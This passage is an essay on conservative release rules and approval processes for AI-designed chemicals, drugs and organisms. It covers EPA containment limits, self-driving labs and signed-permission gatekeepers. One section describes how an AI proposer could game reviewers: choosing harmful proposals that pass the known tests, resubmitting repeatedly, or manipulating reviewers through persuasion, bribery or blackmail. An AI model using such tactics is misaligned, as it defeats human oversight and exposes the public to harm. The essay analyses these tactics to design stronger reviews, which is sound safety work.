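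EPA's own approach is to control what reaches air, water and soil. *Policy on Standardized Risk Management for Mixed Metal Oxide (MMO)* (Barash, 2026), by the director of EPA's New Chemicals Division, sets out the conditions the division intends to impose on this whole family of cathodes. Companies may use the powder only in batteries. They must capture most of the dust, for example 99%, and may release none of the powder into water. The provisional limit for air at the edge of the site is 0.13 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over 14 days. Most of the conditions lapse once the powder is inside a battery, because EPA expects no exposure while it stays there. Beveridge & Diamond note that under a rule EPA proposed in April 2026, these conditions would apply again as soon as someone shreds the battery.

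Disposal is difficult even under this approach. Barash allows only incineration or a hazardous waste landfill, and incineration does not destroy the metals. EPA estimates that 99.9% of the material ends up in the ash, which then goes to a landfill. By that estimate, burning 10 tonnes would leave about 10 kg outside the ash. EPA also rates these materials as very persistent. A rule that no new cathode may ever reach soil would ban them all. Allowing lined landfills would keep the material out of soil only as long as the linings last.

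Batteries can also catch fire, as happened in January 2025 at the world's largest battery storage site, at Moss Landing in California. San José State University's *Moss Landing Marine Laboratories Scientists Confirm Metal Fallout in Elkhorn Slough* reports that the fire left a patchy layer of nickel, cobalt and manganese, only millimetres thick, on nearby wetlands. Rain and tides soon washed much of it off the surface, presumably moving the metals elsewhere. UC ANR's *Moss landing and elkhorn slough*, a limited study by the University of California's agriculture division, found metals within normal ranges in the farm fields it tested. A gatekeeper would have to account for the chance of such a fire, but it could estimate that chance from ordinary records of how often batteries burn.

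Estimating the harm from an escape is also easier for a cathode than for a drug. When EPA has no toxicity data on a new cathode or a similar one, it assumes that the metals leach out and that fish and other animals absorb them. It then adjusts each metal's known toxicity for its share of the material. Dissolved nickel causes long-term harm to water fleas at about 0.04 milligrams per litre, so for a cathode that is 20% nickel, EPA uses a figure five times as high, about 0.2. This method resembles a sound overapproximation. It probably overstates the harm, because most of the metal may stay in the powder, but it requires no experiments on the new material.

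The method works because most of the danger in a metal oxide comes from its metals. It would be useless for drugs, since the same few elements make up both vitamins and poisons. Even for materials, EPA's assessment does not cover nano-sized particles, whose size and shape can matter as much as their composition. The cathode is also only one part of the battery. *Deciphering the Chemical Footprint of Renewables*, a review, reports that battery factories have released fluorinated chemicals called bis-FASIs, which slow the swimming of water fleas at concentrations below 10 nanograms per litre (0.01 parts per billion).

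For enclosed materials, it seems most sensible to interpret a restriction on release as a limit on what reaches air, water and soil. Useful products can then leave the factory, and inspectors can measure whether it complies. But setting the limit takes some knowledge of the hazard.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

Research before production is well suited to containment. In a self-driving laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots carry out the synthesis, and instruments measure the result. The software then updates its estimate of what works and proposes the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this design to Eve, a robot for drug discovery. It also warns that AI agents now need to be more reliable, because a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard.

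*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that operates inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen. The team used it to look for solid materials that conduct lithium, for use in future batteries. The cabinet is sealed to keep air out, because traces of water spoil many of these compounds, but the seal also helps keep the chemicals in.

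One AI agent looks for results that don't fit and proposes experiments to explain them. Another looks for patterns and extends them to untried mixtures. Robots then weigh, mix and heat the powders and grind the product. X-rays show which crystals have formed, an electrical test shows how easily lithium moves through them, and both results go back to the agents.

The laboratory made 352 samples from combinations of 19 metals. Of the first 75 samples the agents proposed, one (1.33%) conducted well and had the right crystal structure, compared with four (5.33%) of the last 75. If the agents had learned nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

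The furnaces limit the laboratory's output. Weighing, mixing and grinding take a little over an hour per sample, but heating takes 21 hours on average. With two furnaces that hold six samples each, the laboratory can make at most about 14 samples a day, however fast its software is. People also cover the samples with film and take them to an X-ray machine outside the glovebox, so a strict containment rule would require a larger sealed space with the machine inside it.

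Other laboratories have reported larger gains. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Ju Li's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system called CRESt, which explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. It found an eight-element catalyst for a fuel cell that runs on formate, a simple salt. The catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, partly because it needs less of that expensive metal. The researchers could measure the catalyst's performance indoors, and that measurement is better evidence of usefulness than a new crystal would be.

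The same year, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a way to collect at least ten times as much data. Chemicals flow continuously through the laboratory while instruments measure them, so the system doesn't have to wait for each reaction to settle. The method also uses less of each chemical, so a sealed laboratory has less waste to contain.

### Were the new materials new?

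Much of the excitement about this research began on 29 November 2023, when *Nature* published two papers. One presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system that had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it rated as the most stable. The other, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

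Chemists soon disputed both claims. 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI* reports that Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a random sample of GNoME's 380,000 structures and found none that was credible, useful and new. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" when it had no demonstrated use. DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. This criticism concerned GNoME's predictions, not the A-Lab's experiments, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out.

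The dispute about the A-Lab was over whether the atoms in its samples were ordered. Databases of predicted crystals give each kind of atom its own places, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a real sample, two elements often share the same places at random, and the X-ray pattern can look much like that of the ordered crystal. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought that roughly two thirds of the compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

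The A-Lab's team has since corrected its paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions as successes.

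The corrected paper still shows that robots can make complicated powders with little help, which is useful even if it isn't discovery. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target. Of the 36 targets it made, 30 came from recipes that software had modelled on published ones. It found better routes to nine targets by learning from its own results, including six whose first recipes had produced none of the target.

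Later tests suggest that predictions work best where chemists already understand the chemistry. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three were new compounds that formed in a predicted structure, and ten came out disordered. They made every sample by arc melting, which is quick and cheap, so another method might have produced more. They also describe one group that made 15 of 16 compounds in a single well-understood chemical family, and another that tried 15 compounds of a different kind and made none.

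*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that automated tools have not considerably changed the overall rate at which people discover and make materials. Predictions now outnumber experiments by orders of magnitude, so a constrained AI would help more by testing candidates than by proposing new ones.

The dispute also matters for the physical rules, because a gatekeeper that enforces a no-novel-release rule has to identify what is new. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened their targets against the databases but later found four compositions in the older literature, one of them in a paper from 1974. A gatekeeper that relied on a database would have made the same mistake of treating old compounds as new, which is safe. But if a gatekeeper cannot distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one, it might mistake a new material for a familiar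 one and release it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an automated laboratory cannot detect a failure it does not measure.

### Exemptions that chemical law already allows

The US Toxic Substances Control Act normally requires a company to notify EPA before making a new industrial chemical, but it exempts small quantities made solely for research and development. There is no fixed limit, but the company may make no more than the research reasonably needs. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn the people involved about any health risk it has reason to suspect. It must also keep records, which must be more detailed if it makes over 100 kg a year. It may send samples to other researchers if it passes on the warnings, and it may dispose of what is left under ordinary waste law. Nobody knows how often laboratories use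 this exemption because they don't have to report it.

The research exemption is far looser than a containment rule. It relies on small amounts and a responsible human, and an AI would make both less effective as safeguards. At full speed, the glovebox laboratory could make about 5,000 samples a year. At 5 grams each, they would total only 25 kg, but the chance that at least one substance is dangerous grows with the number of substances, not their weight. One supervisor could hardly think carefully about the roughly 14 new compounds made each day.

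Another US exemption covers commercial production with low release and exposure, and its conditions come close to a containment rule with numbers in it:

- The public must not touch the substance, and must not breathe it except for traces from incineration.
- Nobody may get more than 1 milligram a year of it from drinking water.
- Workers need protection against breathing it or getting it on their skin.
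- Its concentration in rivers and lakes must stay at or below one part per billion, unless EPA approves a higher figure.
- Incineration may add at most 1 microgram per cubic metre to the air, as a yearly average.
- None of it may go into groundwater, land or landfill unless the company shows that it would hardly move through groundwater.

EPA has 30 days to review an application. Companies rarely use this exemption and apply far more often for a simpler one that covers up to 10,000 kg a year. EPA can refuse either exemption if it finds that the substance may cause serious harm, such as cancer. It might refuse a cathode powder that meets the release limits, because it considers these powders carcinogenic. EPA therefore has to judge the hazard even when an exemption is based on low release.

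In the European Union, companies must register a chemical once they make or import at least a tonne of it a year. Registration can require costly tests, so the law offers a five-year exemption for "product and process orientated research and development", which includes trials in pilot plants. A company can usually start two weeks after telling the European Chemicals Agency what the substance is, how much it expects to make and which customers will help test it. It must not exceed the amount the research needs.

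The agency can require that only the staff of the company and its listed customers handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that the public never gets it, even inside a product. It can also make the company collect any leftover substance. It may extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten if the substance is only for medicines or never goes on the market.

This would suit a new cathode quite well. A battery company could make it in a pilot plant, and a carmaker on the list could put it in test cars that only its own staff drive. Engineers would learn how the battery ages on real roads, and the company would know where all of the material was. An AI's rules could allow the same arrangement if they defined "controlled premises" to include a short list of named partners.

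However, these exemptions rely on companies to report honestly what they make and what they suspect about it. People who distrust the AI that designed a substance would want independent measurements as well.

### Better factories without new substances

Manufacturers can also gain a good deal from AI without making any new substance. They can use it to schedule machines better, save energy and turn more of their raw materials into product. A plant that raises its yield from 80% to 88% makes 10% more product from the same inputs and wastes 40% less.

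In early 2022, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days without a break. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because ordinary automatic controls could not control the column. After a trial of about a year, the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently. The two companies reported in 2023 that it had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control.

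That figure comes from the companies and covers a single column. It is probably also on the high side, because the comparison was with people turning valves. Luo and colleagues (2022) at Google and DeepMind replaced the automatic controls on cooling systems at two commercial sites with an AI and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Savings of that size would still be worth a lot across an industry.

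The no-novel-release rule hardly affects this work, as long as the AI keeps to conditions the plant has used before. A hotter reactor, for example, might produce a by-product nobody has seen. The containment rule is harder to apply, because a factory isn't sealed and an AI that tries new settings is running an experiment. The simplest solution is a default-deny rule that lists a permitted range for each temperature, pressure and flow.

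The 2026 revision of Dalrymple's ARIA thesis lists grid balancing and supply chain management among its most valuable applications. In some cases the AI would only give advice, such as a delivery plan with a guarantee that people can check. In others it would run the system alongside a monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee would cover all three together. The thesis describes aims and does not report savings from any grid or supply chain that already works this way.

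### Why control problems suit a guarantee

An electricity grid follows laws that engineers can write down. Britain's grid has to stay close to 50 hertz, and if a power station fails, the frequency begins to fall at a rate of P × f / (2E), where P is the missing power, f is the frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. If 1.8 gigawatts disappear while the generators hold 120 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 1.8 × 50 / 240, or about 0.38 hertz per second. The frequency would then drop by half a hertz in about 1.3 seconds unless something stopped it. A verifier can use this to work out how much battery power has to respond, and how quickly.

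The verifier can use bounds instead of exact figures. If the grid never loses more than 1.8 gigawatts at once and the generators always hold at least 120 gigawatt-seconds, those two bounds limit how fast the frequency can begin to fall. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on the same idea when it argues that a model can be useful even if it only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting its value.

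Bounds are also enough for a simple safety proof about a chemical reactor. Suppose a vessel must stay below 150°C. Its temperature cannot rise by more than 2 degrees a minute, a monitor reads it every minute, and emergency cooling stops any rise within three minutes. If the monitor starts the cooling at the first reading of 140°C or more, the temperature may already have reached 142°C, but it can rise at most another 6 degrees before the cooling works, so it never exceeds 148°C. The AI can operate freely at lower temperatures, and nobody has to understand how it makes its decisions.

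Real plants have many variables that affect one another, so proofs are harder to find. The 2026 thesis suggests that AI may be able to search for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but fairly easy to check. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction keeps reducing the ball's energy, so we know the ball must settle at the bottom without tracing its path. If an AI finds a quantity that behaves the same way for a power grid, a small trusted program can confirm that the grid will settle after a disturbance.

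Even well-understood systems can fail in a way that the proof does not cover. Investigators found that the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began when excessive voltage made generators disconnect one after another. A proof about frequency alone would not have covered this, but engineers already knew about voltage and could have added it to the specification.

Researchers looking for a new material often don't know which variables to add. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. Most of those reactions were too slow, but in other cases an ingredient evaporated, a melt failed to crystallise or the original prediction was wrong. Nobody can give a reliable limit on how much heat an untried mixture will release, or on how toxic the product will be to fish. A verifier could still prove things about the laboratory itself, such as that the furnace will not overheat and the glovebox will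 hold its pressure.

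## Does an approval process for exceptions solve the safety problem or move it?

Most new drugs and many new materials must leave the laboratory to be useful, so under conservative rules each needs an exception. Critics argue that deciding which exceptions are safe is the same problem the rules were supposed to avoid.

### From proposal to release

Nobody has run an exception process for a very capable AI, but existing proposals suggest what one would look like. For the kidney pill, it might go like this:

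1. The AI asks for a particular molecule to leave the building and states how much, where it would go and what for.
2. Robots and staff collect evidence inside containment, for example from tests on cells and animals and from measurements of how quickly the molecule breaks down in river water.
3. A review body studies the evidence and decides, as an NIH committee did for recombinant DNA.
4. If the review body agrees, it signs a digital permission and sends it to the gatekeeper.
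5. The gatekeeper checks the signature and lets out only what the permission covers, such as 200 grams for one hospital by the end of the year.
6. Doctors and inspectors look for harm. If they find none, the review body signs permissions for larger amounts.
7. If they find harm, the review body withdraws the permission and the gatekeeper stops any further release.

The signature uses ordinary cryptography. The review body keeps one key secret and gives the gatekeeper a matching public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and each signature is valid only for the exact text signed, so changing one atom in the formula or one digit in the quantity makes the check fail. The gatekeeper can check the signature without knowing any chemistry.

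The gatekeeper also has to verify that the flask at the door contains the molecule named in the permission, which takes a measurement that could be wrong. DNA is easier to check because a synthesis machine builds it from a text file, which the gatekeeper can compare with the permission before the machine makes anything.

### A biosafety board and a locked machine

Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis is a good example of an approval process for exceptions. A biosafety board would write a list of permitted sequences, and he has suggested that a regulatory committee could sign further ones for new research. He thinks the creator of a system should have to demonstrate that it is safe. He points out that anyone can now buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars, with no control over what it makes.

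Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe enforcing rules in hardware through "provable contracts", in which a secure chip checks that an action meets formal rules before the machine can carry it out. If sensors detect tampering, the chip erases its cryptographic keys. They also suggest that some devices should destroy dangerous chemicals or organisms when someone breaks in, like the demolition charge in Drexler's laboratory. They admit that an attacker could trigger these defences deliberately to stop the work. A higher-level contract would control how people may change the rules, for example by a set voting procedure.

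SecureDNA, a project that screens DNA orders for hazards, has published a design with similar permissions. A laboratory sends the DNA supplier a certificate listing the genomes its biosafety committee has approved it to work with. The supplier's synthesis machine compares the order with the certificate and doesn't screen any sequences that match.

SecureDNA's certificates let researchers order sequences that are already on a list of hazards. A committee that approves work on the anthrax bacterium knows a great deal about anthrax, but under Omohundro's default-deny rule it would also have to approve sequences that nobody has studied.

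### The knowledge the rule was meant to avoid

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, gives the best-known statement of the objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says of the guaranteed safe approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". People who doubted that the AI was safe now have to be convinced that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

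Hatfield-Dodds also criticises requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans, which he says would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Omohundro has replied that he never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. But in the 2023 paper, he and Tegmark wrote that these machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable. The version with a biosafety board is more modest and much easier to defend.

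*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses the arguments of another critic, Andrew Dickson, who thinks the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

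Ammann answered Dickson with her coarse screen for viruses that can enter human cells, which doesn't require anyone to simulate the body. This is a good answer for the rule, but the review body sees only the viruses that fail the screen, and it must distinguish a helpful gene therapy from a virus that enters cells and does harm. Deciding whether to grant an exception therefore requires the detailed biological knowledge that the conservative rule was designed to do without.

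### What is gained by moving the burden

Defenders can accept most of this and still think the process worthwhile. In Omohundro's version, the proof only has to show that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature. The safety judgement rests on experiments, as it does for medicines now. Regulators approve a pill based on what happened to the animals and people who took it, without simulating the body's 36 trillion cells.

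An approval process also requires far fewer judgements. In the kidney example, only one of the twenty molecules did well enough for anyone to want it outside. A gatekeeper that had to prove every molecule safe before the robots made it would have had to judge all twenty with no data. The review body has to judge only one, which is still hard, but it has the results of tests on cells and mice.

The number of things people can make may grow again if they combine permitted ones. Biologists can join two pieces of DNA to make a longer one. If the board has permitted 1,000 sequences, there are almost a million ways to join one to another, and the board has reviewed none of the results. It would have to consider what each sequence could become part of, or control the joining as well.

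Enforcement is also difficult. Dickson asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden flaw in its circuits. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware, but Tegmark and Omohundro list detecting every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem.

A bet gives some idea of how far along this work is. *Provably Safe AI*, which summarises a 2024 discussion between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, suggests designing a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against a defender's $1,000 that this wouldn't happen. To win, the defender needs a verified design and three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then survive attempts by experts through 2027. The defender later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project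 had started. This is evidence of little effort rather than impossibility, but a lock is far simpler than a DNA synthesiser. Proving enforcement still looks much easier than proving that a new virus is harmless.

### Does it still deserve the name of a guarantee?

A harmful product can get out with the review body's permission or without it. So for each proposal, the chance of a harmful release is at most the chance that enforcement fails plus the chance that the review body approves something harmful.

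Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are harmful, and the reviewers miss 5% of the harmful ones. On average, 0.5 harmful products get through, or one for every 2,000 proposals. If enforcement fails once in a million proposals, it adds only 0.2% to that risk. Better reviewers would therefore protect the public far more than better proofs about the hardware, which could remove only that 0.2%.

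Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from Level 0 to Level 10. They say strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked. A standard set of tests is Level 2. On their separate scale for safety specifications, which goes up to Level 7, a pool of human judges relying on intuition is Level 1. A review body with good laboratory data should do better than intuition, but it would still be much closer to the bottom of these scales than to the top.

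Ammann says a guarantee doesn't require certainty, since a proof that some failure has at most a 1% chance also counts. That is fair, but the reviewers' 5% would be an estimate from cases where the truth later became known, not a proven limit, and it holds only if future proposals resemble those cases. One commenter on her post thought "guaranteed" was the wrong word for an approach that is one imperfect layer of protection among several. Another said planning to monitor for surprises was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

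An approval process can guarantee that nothing new is released without permission, but not that nothing harmful is released. Similarly, a pharmacist can guarantee never to hand over a drug without a prescription, but patients can still be hurt if the doctor prescribes the wrong drug. The narrower guarantee is still valuable with a very capable AI, because the AI cannot skip the review.

### A proposer that learns to pass

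The estimate of 0.5 assumes that the harmful proposals are no better disguised than those the reviewers caught in the past. If the AI instead chooses harmful proposals that look safe, and half of them pass, then 5 of the 10 get through. That is ten times the estimate, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that a substitute measure of harm in a safety specification may work well in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They also point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

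This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. Suppose a company rewards its AI for every approval. The AI designs 10,000 products, 100 of them harmful, and screens them with the same tests that the reviewers use. The tests catch 95 of the harmful products, so the AI drops those and proposes the rest. The other 5 harmful products pass again when the reviewers repeat the tests. The review adds nothing because the AI had already used the same tests to choose what to propose.

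People have also gamed tests deliberately. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by driving some of the cars with measuring equipment on board.

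An AI that can't predict what reviewers will approve could keep submitting proposals. If each harmful proposal has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k passes is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 51% for 14 proposals and 90% for 45. Real reviewers would probably notice a run of similar proposals, but they might also get tired and become less careful.

The AI could also target the reviewers. Tegmark and Omohundro think advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that small groups with a lot of power would become targets. They want hardware, rather than people, to enforce precisely stated conditions. But nobody can state precisely what makes a new molecule safe in a river, so Omohundro needs a board, which would be the kind of small, powerful group they expect AI to target.

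Requiring several signatures would help. If seven reviewers each have a 5% chance of being fooled, independently of one another, the chance that at least five of them are fooled is about 6 in a million. But they would all read the same file. If its data are false, they could all make the same mistake, and the chance could be close to 5% again, or much higher. The reviewers therefore also need separate evidence.

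Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof is completely trustworthy against an adversary, because evidence is easy to manufacture. That would count against every exception that depends on experiments. The claim seems too strong, though, because an AI can't easily fake an experiment that others run on a sample it didn't choose.

### Making the review harder to game

The most useful protection is probably to have a second laboratory, with no connection to the AI, make the substance from the recipe and choose its own tests. That laboratory would need its own sealed rooms, and people would have to check the recipe for hidden dangers first. But the AI could no longer leave out a bad result or send an unusually pure sample.

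The second laboratory's suppliers matter too. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gives the example of an engineer's model of a steel beam, which may be correct for ordinary steel but fails if an adversary has altered how the factory makes the beams. Similarly, the second laboratory should not buy its chemicals or analysis software from the AI it is checking.

If each review misses 5% of harmful proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, an average of 0.025 out of 10 harmful proposals get through both. If the AI has learned to get half of them past the first review but knows nothing useful about the second, the average rises to 0.25. If both reviews have the same blind spot, the second won't catch the harmful proposals that the first misses because of it. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning about unrelated failures for machines with two redundant parts, and it has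 the same weakness there.

Reviewers could also choose their tests at random after the AI has committed to a design. Suppose there are 200 possible tests, the reviewers can run only 40, and a harmful molecule would fail 10 of the 200. If the AI can predict which 40 they will run, it can look for a harmful molecule that passes all of them. If the reviewers draw the 40 at random, they have about a 90% chance of including at least one that the molecule fails. Random selection requires no extra tests, but it doesn't catch a harm that none of the 200 can detect.

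Limiting the number of proposals makes repeated attempts less useful. An AI that may submit only 20 proposals a year has a reason to submit good ones, and the reviewers have more time for each. The reviewers should also be careful about explaining refusals, since every explanation helps the AI learn what passes. The drawback is that an honest chemist would want the explanation to fix the molecule. One compromise is to give the reasons to human scientists, who decide what to tell the AI.

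When many molecules would be suitable, people could pick one at random so that the AI could not deliberately choose a harmful one. This works only if the AI didn't fill the pool with harmful molecules, and it makes no use of any skill the AI has at choosing the best drug.

### Releasing a little at a time

A staged release limits the damage from whatever the review misses. Suppose a drug seriously harms one in 1,000 people who take it. If the first stage has 100 people, there is about a 10% chance that anyone in it is harmed. If the second has 10,000, about 10 people are harmed, and doctors may notice. Stopping there would prevent the roughly 1,000 cases expected in a third stage of a million people.

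Doctors are more likely to notice a rare kind of harm than a common one. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a clinical trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved the drug more than five years earlier, and tens of millions of people had taken it. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so doctors treating individual patients could not easily see that the drug had caused some of them.

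The stages also have to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and nobody knows how long that is for a new substance. If a drug causes damage after five years and each stage lasts one year, all three groups will have taken it before the first person falls ill.

Permissions should expire unless the reviewers renew them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI systems, which would shut down or switch to a safe mode after a fixed period unless they passed verification again. An expiry date works even if nobody notices a problem or someone blocks the order to stop. It also leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants the release to continue.

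The gatekeeper can monitor for unexpected results between renewals. If the review body approved a solvent expecting a certain concentration in a nearby river, a higher reading would mean its model was wrong, and the gatekeeper could stop further releases before anyone knew whether the solvent was harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend checking several sensors against one another, because an attacker might alter the signal from one.

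Stopping further releases doesn't remove what is already in the environment. How much that matters depends on how quickly the substance breaks down. Suppose a factory steadily releases one tonne a year for five years and then stops. If half of the substance breaks down every week, the amount in the environment never exceeds about 28 kg, and less than 30 grams remain ten weeks after the factory stops. If half takes ten years to break down, about 4.2 tonnes have built up when the factory stops, and 2.1 tonnes remain ten years later.

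Researchers in a sealed laboratory can measure how quickly a substance breaks down in samples of river water and soil, although real rivers and soils vary. The review body could allow larger first releases for substances that break down quickly and very small ones for those that persist. The exception process therefore works best for things that people can retrieve or that soon disappear on their own.

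### Why stages fail for anything that spreads

An organism that spreads grows beyond the size of the first stage. If each infected animal infects two others, 10 infected animals lead to 10,240 new infections in the tenth round. Withdrawing permission stops the laboratory from releasing more virus, but by then the animals are producing it themselves.

If each animal infects 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 50 infections. Stages could work in that case. But the review body would have to know, from measurements made inside containment, that the average stays below one everywhere the virus might go. The virus could also change, as the weakened virus in the new polio vaccine did.

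Australia had an accident of this kind in 1995. Scientists were testing a foreign virus that kills rabbits, to see whether the government should use it against the country's enormous wild population. They kept the infected rabbits in quarantined pens on Wardang Island, off the coast of South Australia. In October the virus reached the mainland, possibly carried by flies, and killed millions of rabbits. By the time the government authorised its release in 1996, the careful first stage had already turned into a full release that nobody could reverse. Many Australians wanted the virus to spread, so the mistake did far less harm than it might have.

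In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds asks defenders of guaranteed safety to describe a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped develop the idea of using CRISPR for gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population by passing it to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. A containment rule is part of an answer, since it allows gene drive experiments in a sealed room, but deciding whether to release the animals is much harder.

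Esvelt has warned that even a field trial of a standard gene drive could spread the drive widely. He and his colleagues have proposed "daisy drives" instead, in which each part depends on another part to spread. The population gradually loses the parts, so the drive should stop spreading after some generations. If that worked reliably, a small release would stay fairly small, and the review body could again approve releases in stages. Without a built-in limit, the review body should ask for as much evidence before the first release as it would before approving release everywhere.

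## Can approval keep pace with AI, and what does delay cost?

Suppose a review body can decide 50 cases a year and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a year, so after five years a new case waits about a year. If AI raises arrivals to 500 a year, the backlog grows by 450 a year, and a case that arrives at the end of the first year would wait nine years. If arrivals rose again to 1,000, the body would still decide only 50 a year.

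Better discovery could still improve which 50 proposals reviewers decide on. If the AI ranks its proposals well, reviewers can start with the most valuable instead of the oldest, but then they are relying on the judgement of the system they are supposed to check.

### Two American queues

The FDA mostly keeps up with new medicines. The agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, close to the ten-year average of 47. It met its target date for 44 of them and approved 39 at the first attempt. Reviews usually take 10 to 12 months.

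FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists another 40 approvals by 11 September, a pace of about 57 a year. The agency kept this pace despite losing staff and often changing leaders. Both main review centres are on their sixth head since January 2025, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). A consultant quoted there warns that approvals reflect how well the agency worked many months earlier, so the damage may not show yet.

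New industrial chemicals wait much longer. The law gives EPA 90 days to review a notice, or up to 180 with an extension. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page by the American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby, counts 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, which seems to include exemption requests.

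*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (Engler, 2026), which the former EPA chemist gave to the Senate for an industry coalition, reports that EPA decided 89 notices in 2025 and companies withdrew another 27. At that rate, clearing the queue of 453 notices would take almost four years even if no more arrived.

The backlog grew between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that the agency received 666 valid notices in that period and completed 476. In 2024 it completed 216 and received 192, so the backlog shrank a little. Not all of the delay is EPA's fault, since for 136 of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, the agency was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

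The backlog can also stop growing because companies submit fewer chemicals. Engler says EPA usually received at least 600 notices a year before 2016, but only 156 in fiscal year 2025. He says many companies now sell their new chemicals abroad or give up on them. The backlog therefore understates the effect of delay, because it leaves out the chemicals that companies never submitted.

AI could easily overwhelm a queue like this. If 1% of the roughly 5,000 samples the glovebox laboratory could make each year were worth selling, that laboratory alone would send EPA 50 notices a year, more than half the number the agency decided in 2025.

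### Is review the real limit?

Trials take up most of the 10.5 years between a drug's first human test and its approval. If the FDA cut its review from 12 months to 2, that time would fall by only about 8%.

Testing more candidates would also require more volunteers. At recent success rates, each approved drug requires about 13 candidates in phase 1, seven in phase 2 and two in phase 3. If those trials have 60, 200 and 1,650 people, each approval takes about 5,500 volunteers, and 46 approvals take about 250,000. Ten times as many approvals would take 2.5 million volunteers a year, unless AI improved the success rate. For a rare lung disease, hospitals could not find ten times as many patients even if Congress paid for ten times as many reviewers.

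US law doesn't require a company to run new safety tests on a chemical before it submits a notice to EPA. A company can therefore go from a recipe to a notice fairly quickly, and EPA's review is often the slowest step. Under conservative rules, an AI would probably be limited first by a shortage of reviewers in materials and by a shortage of patients in medicine.

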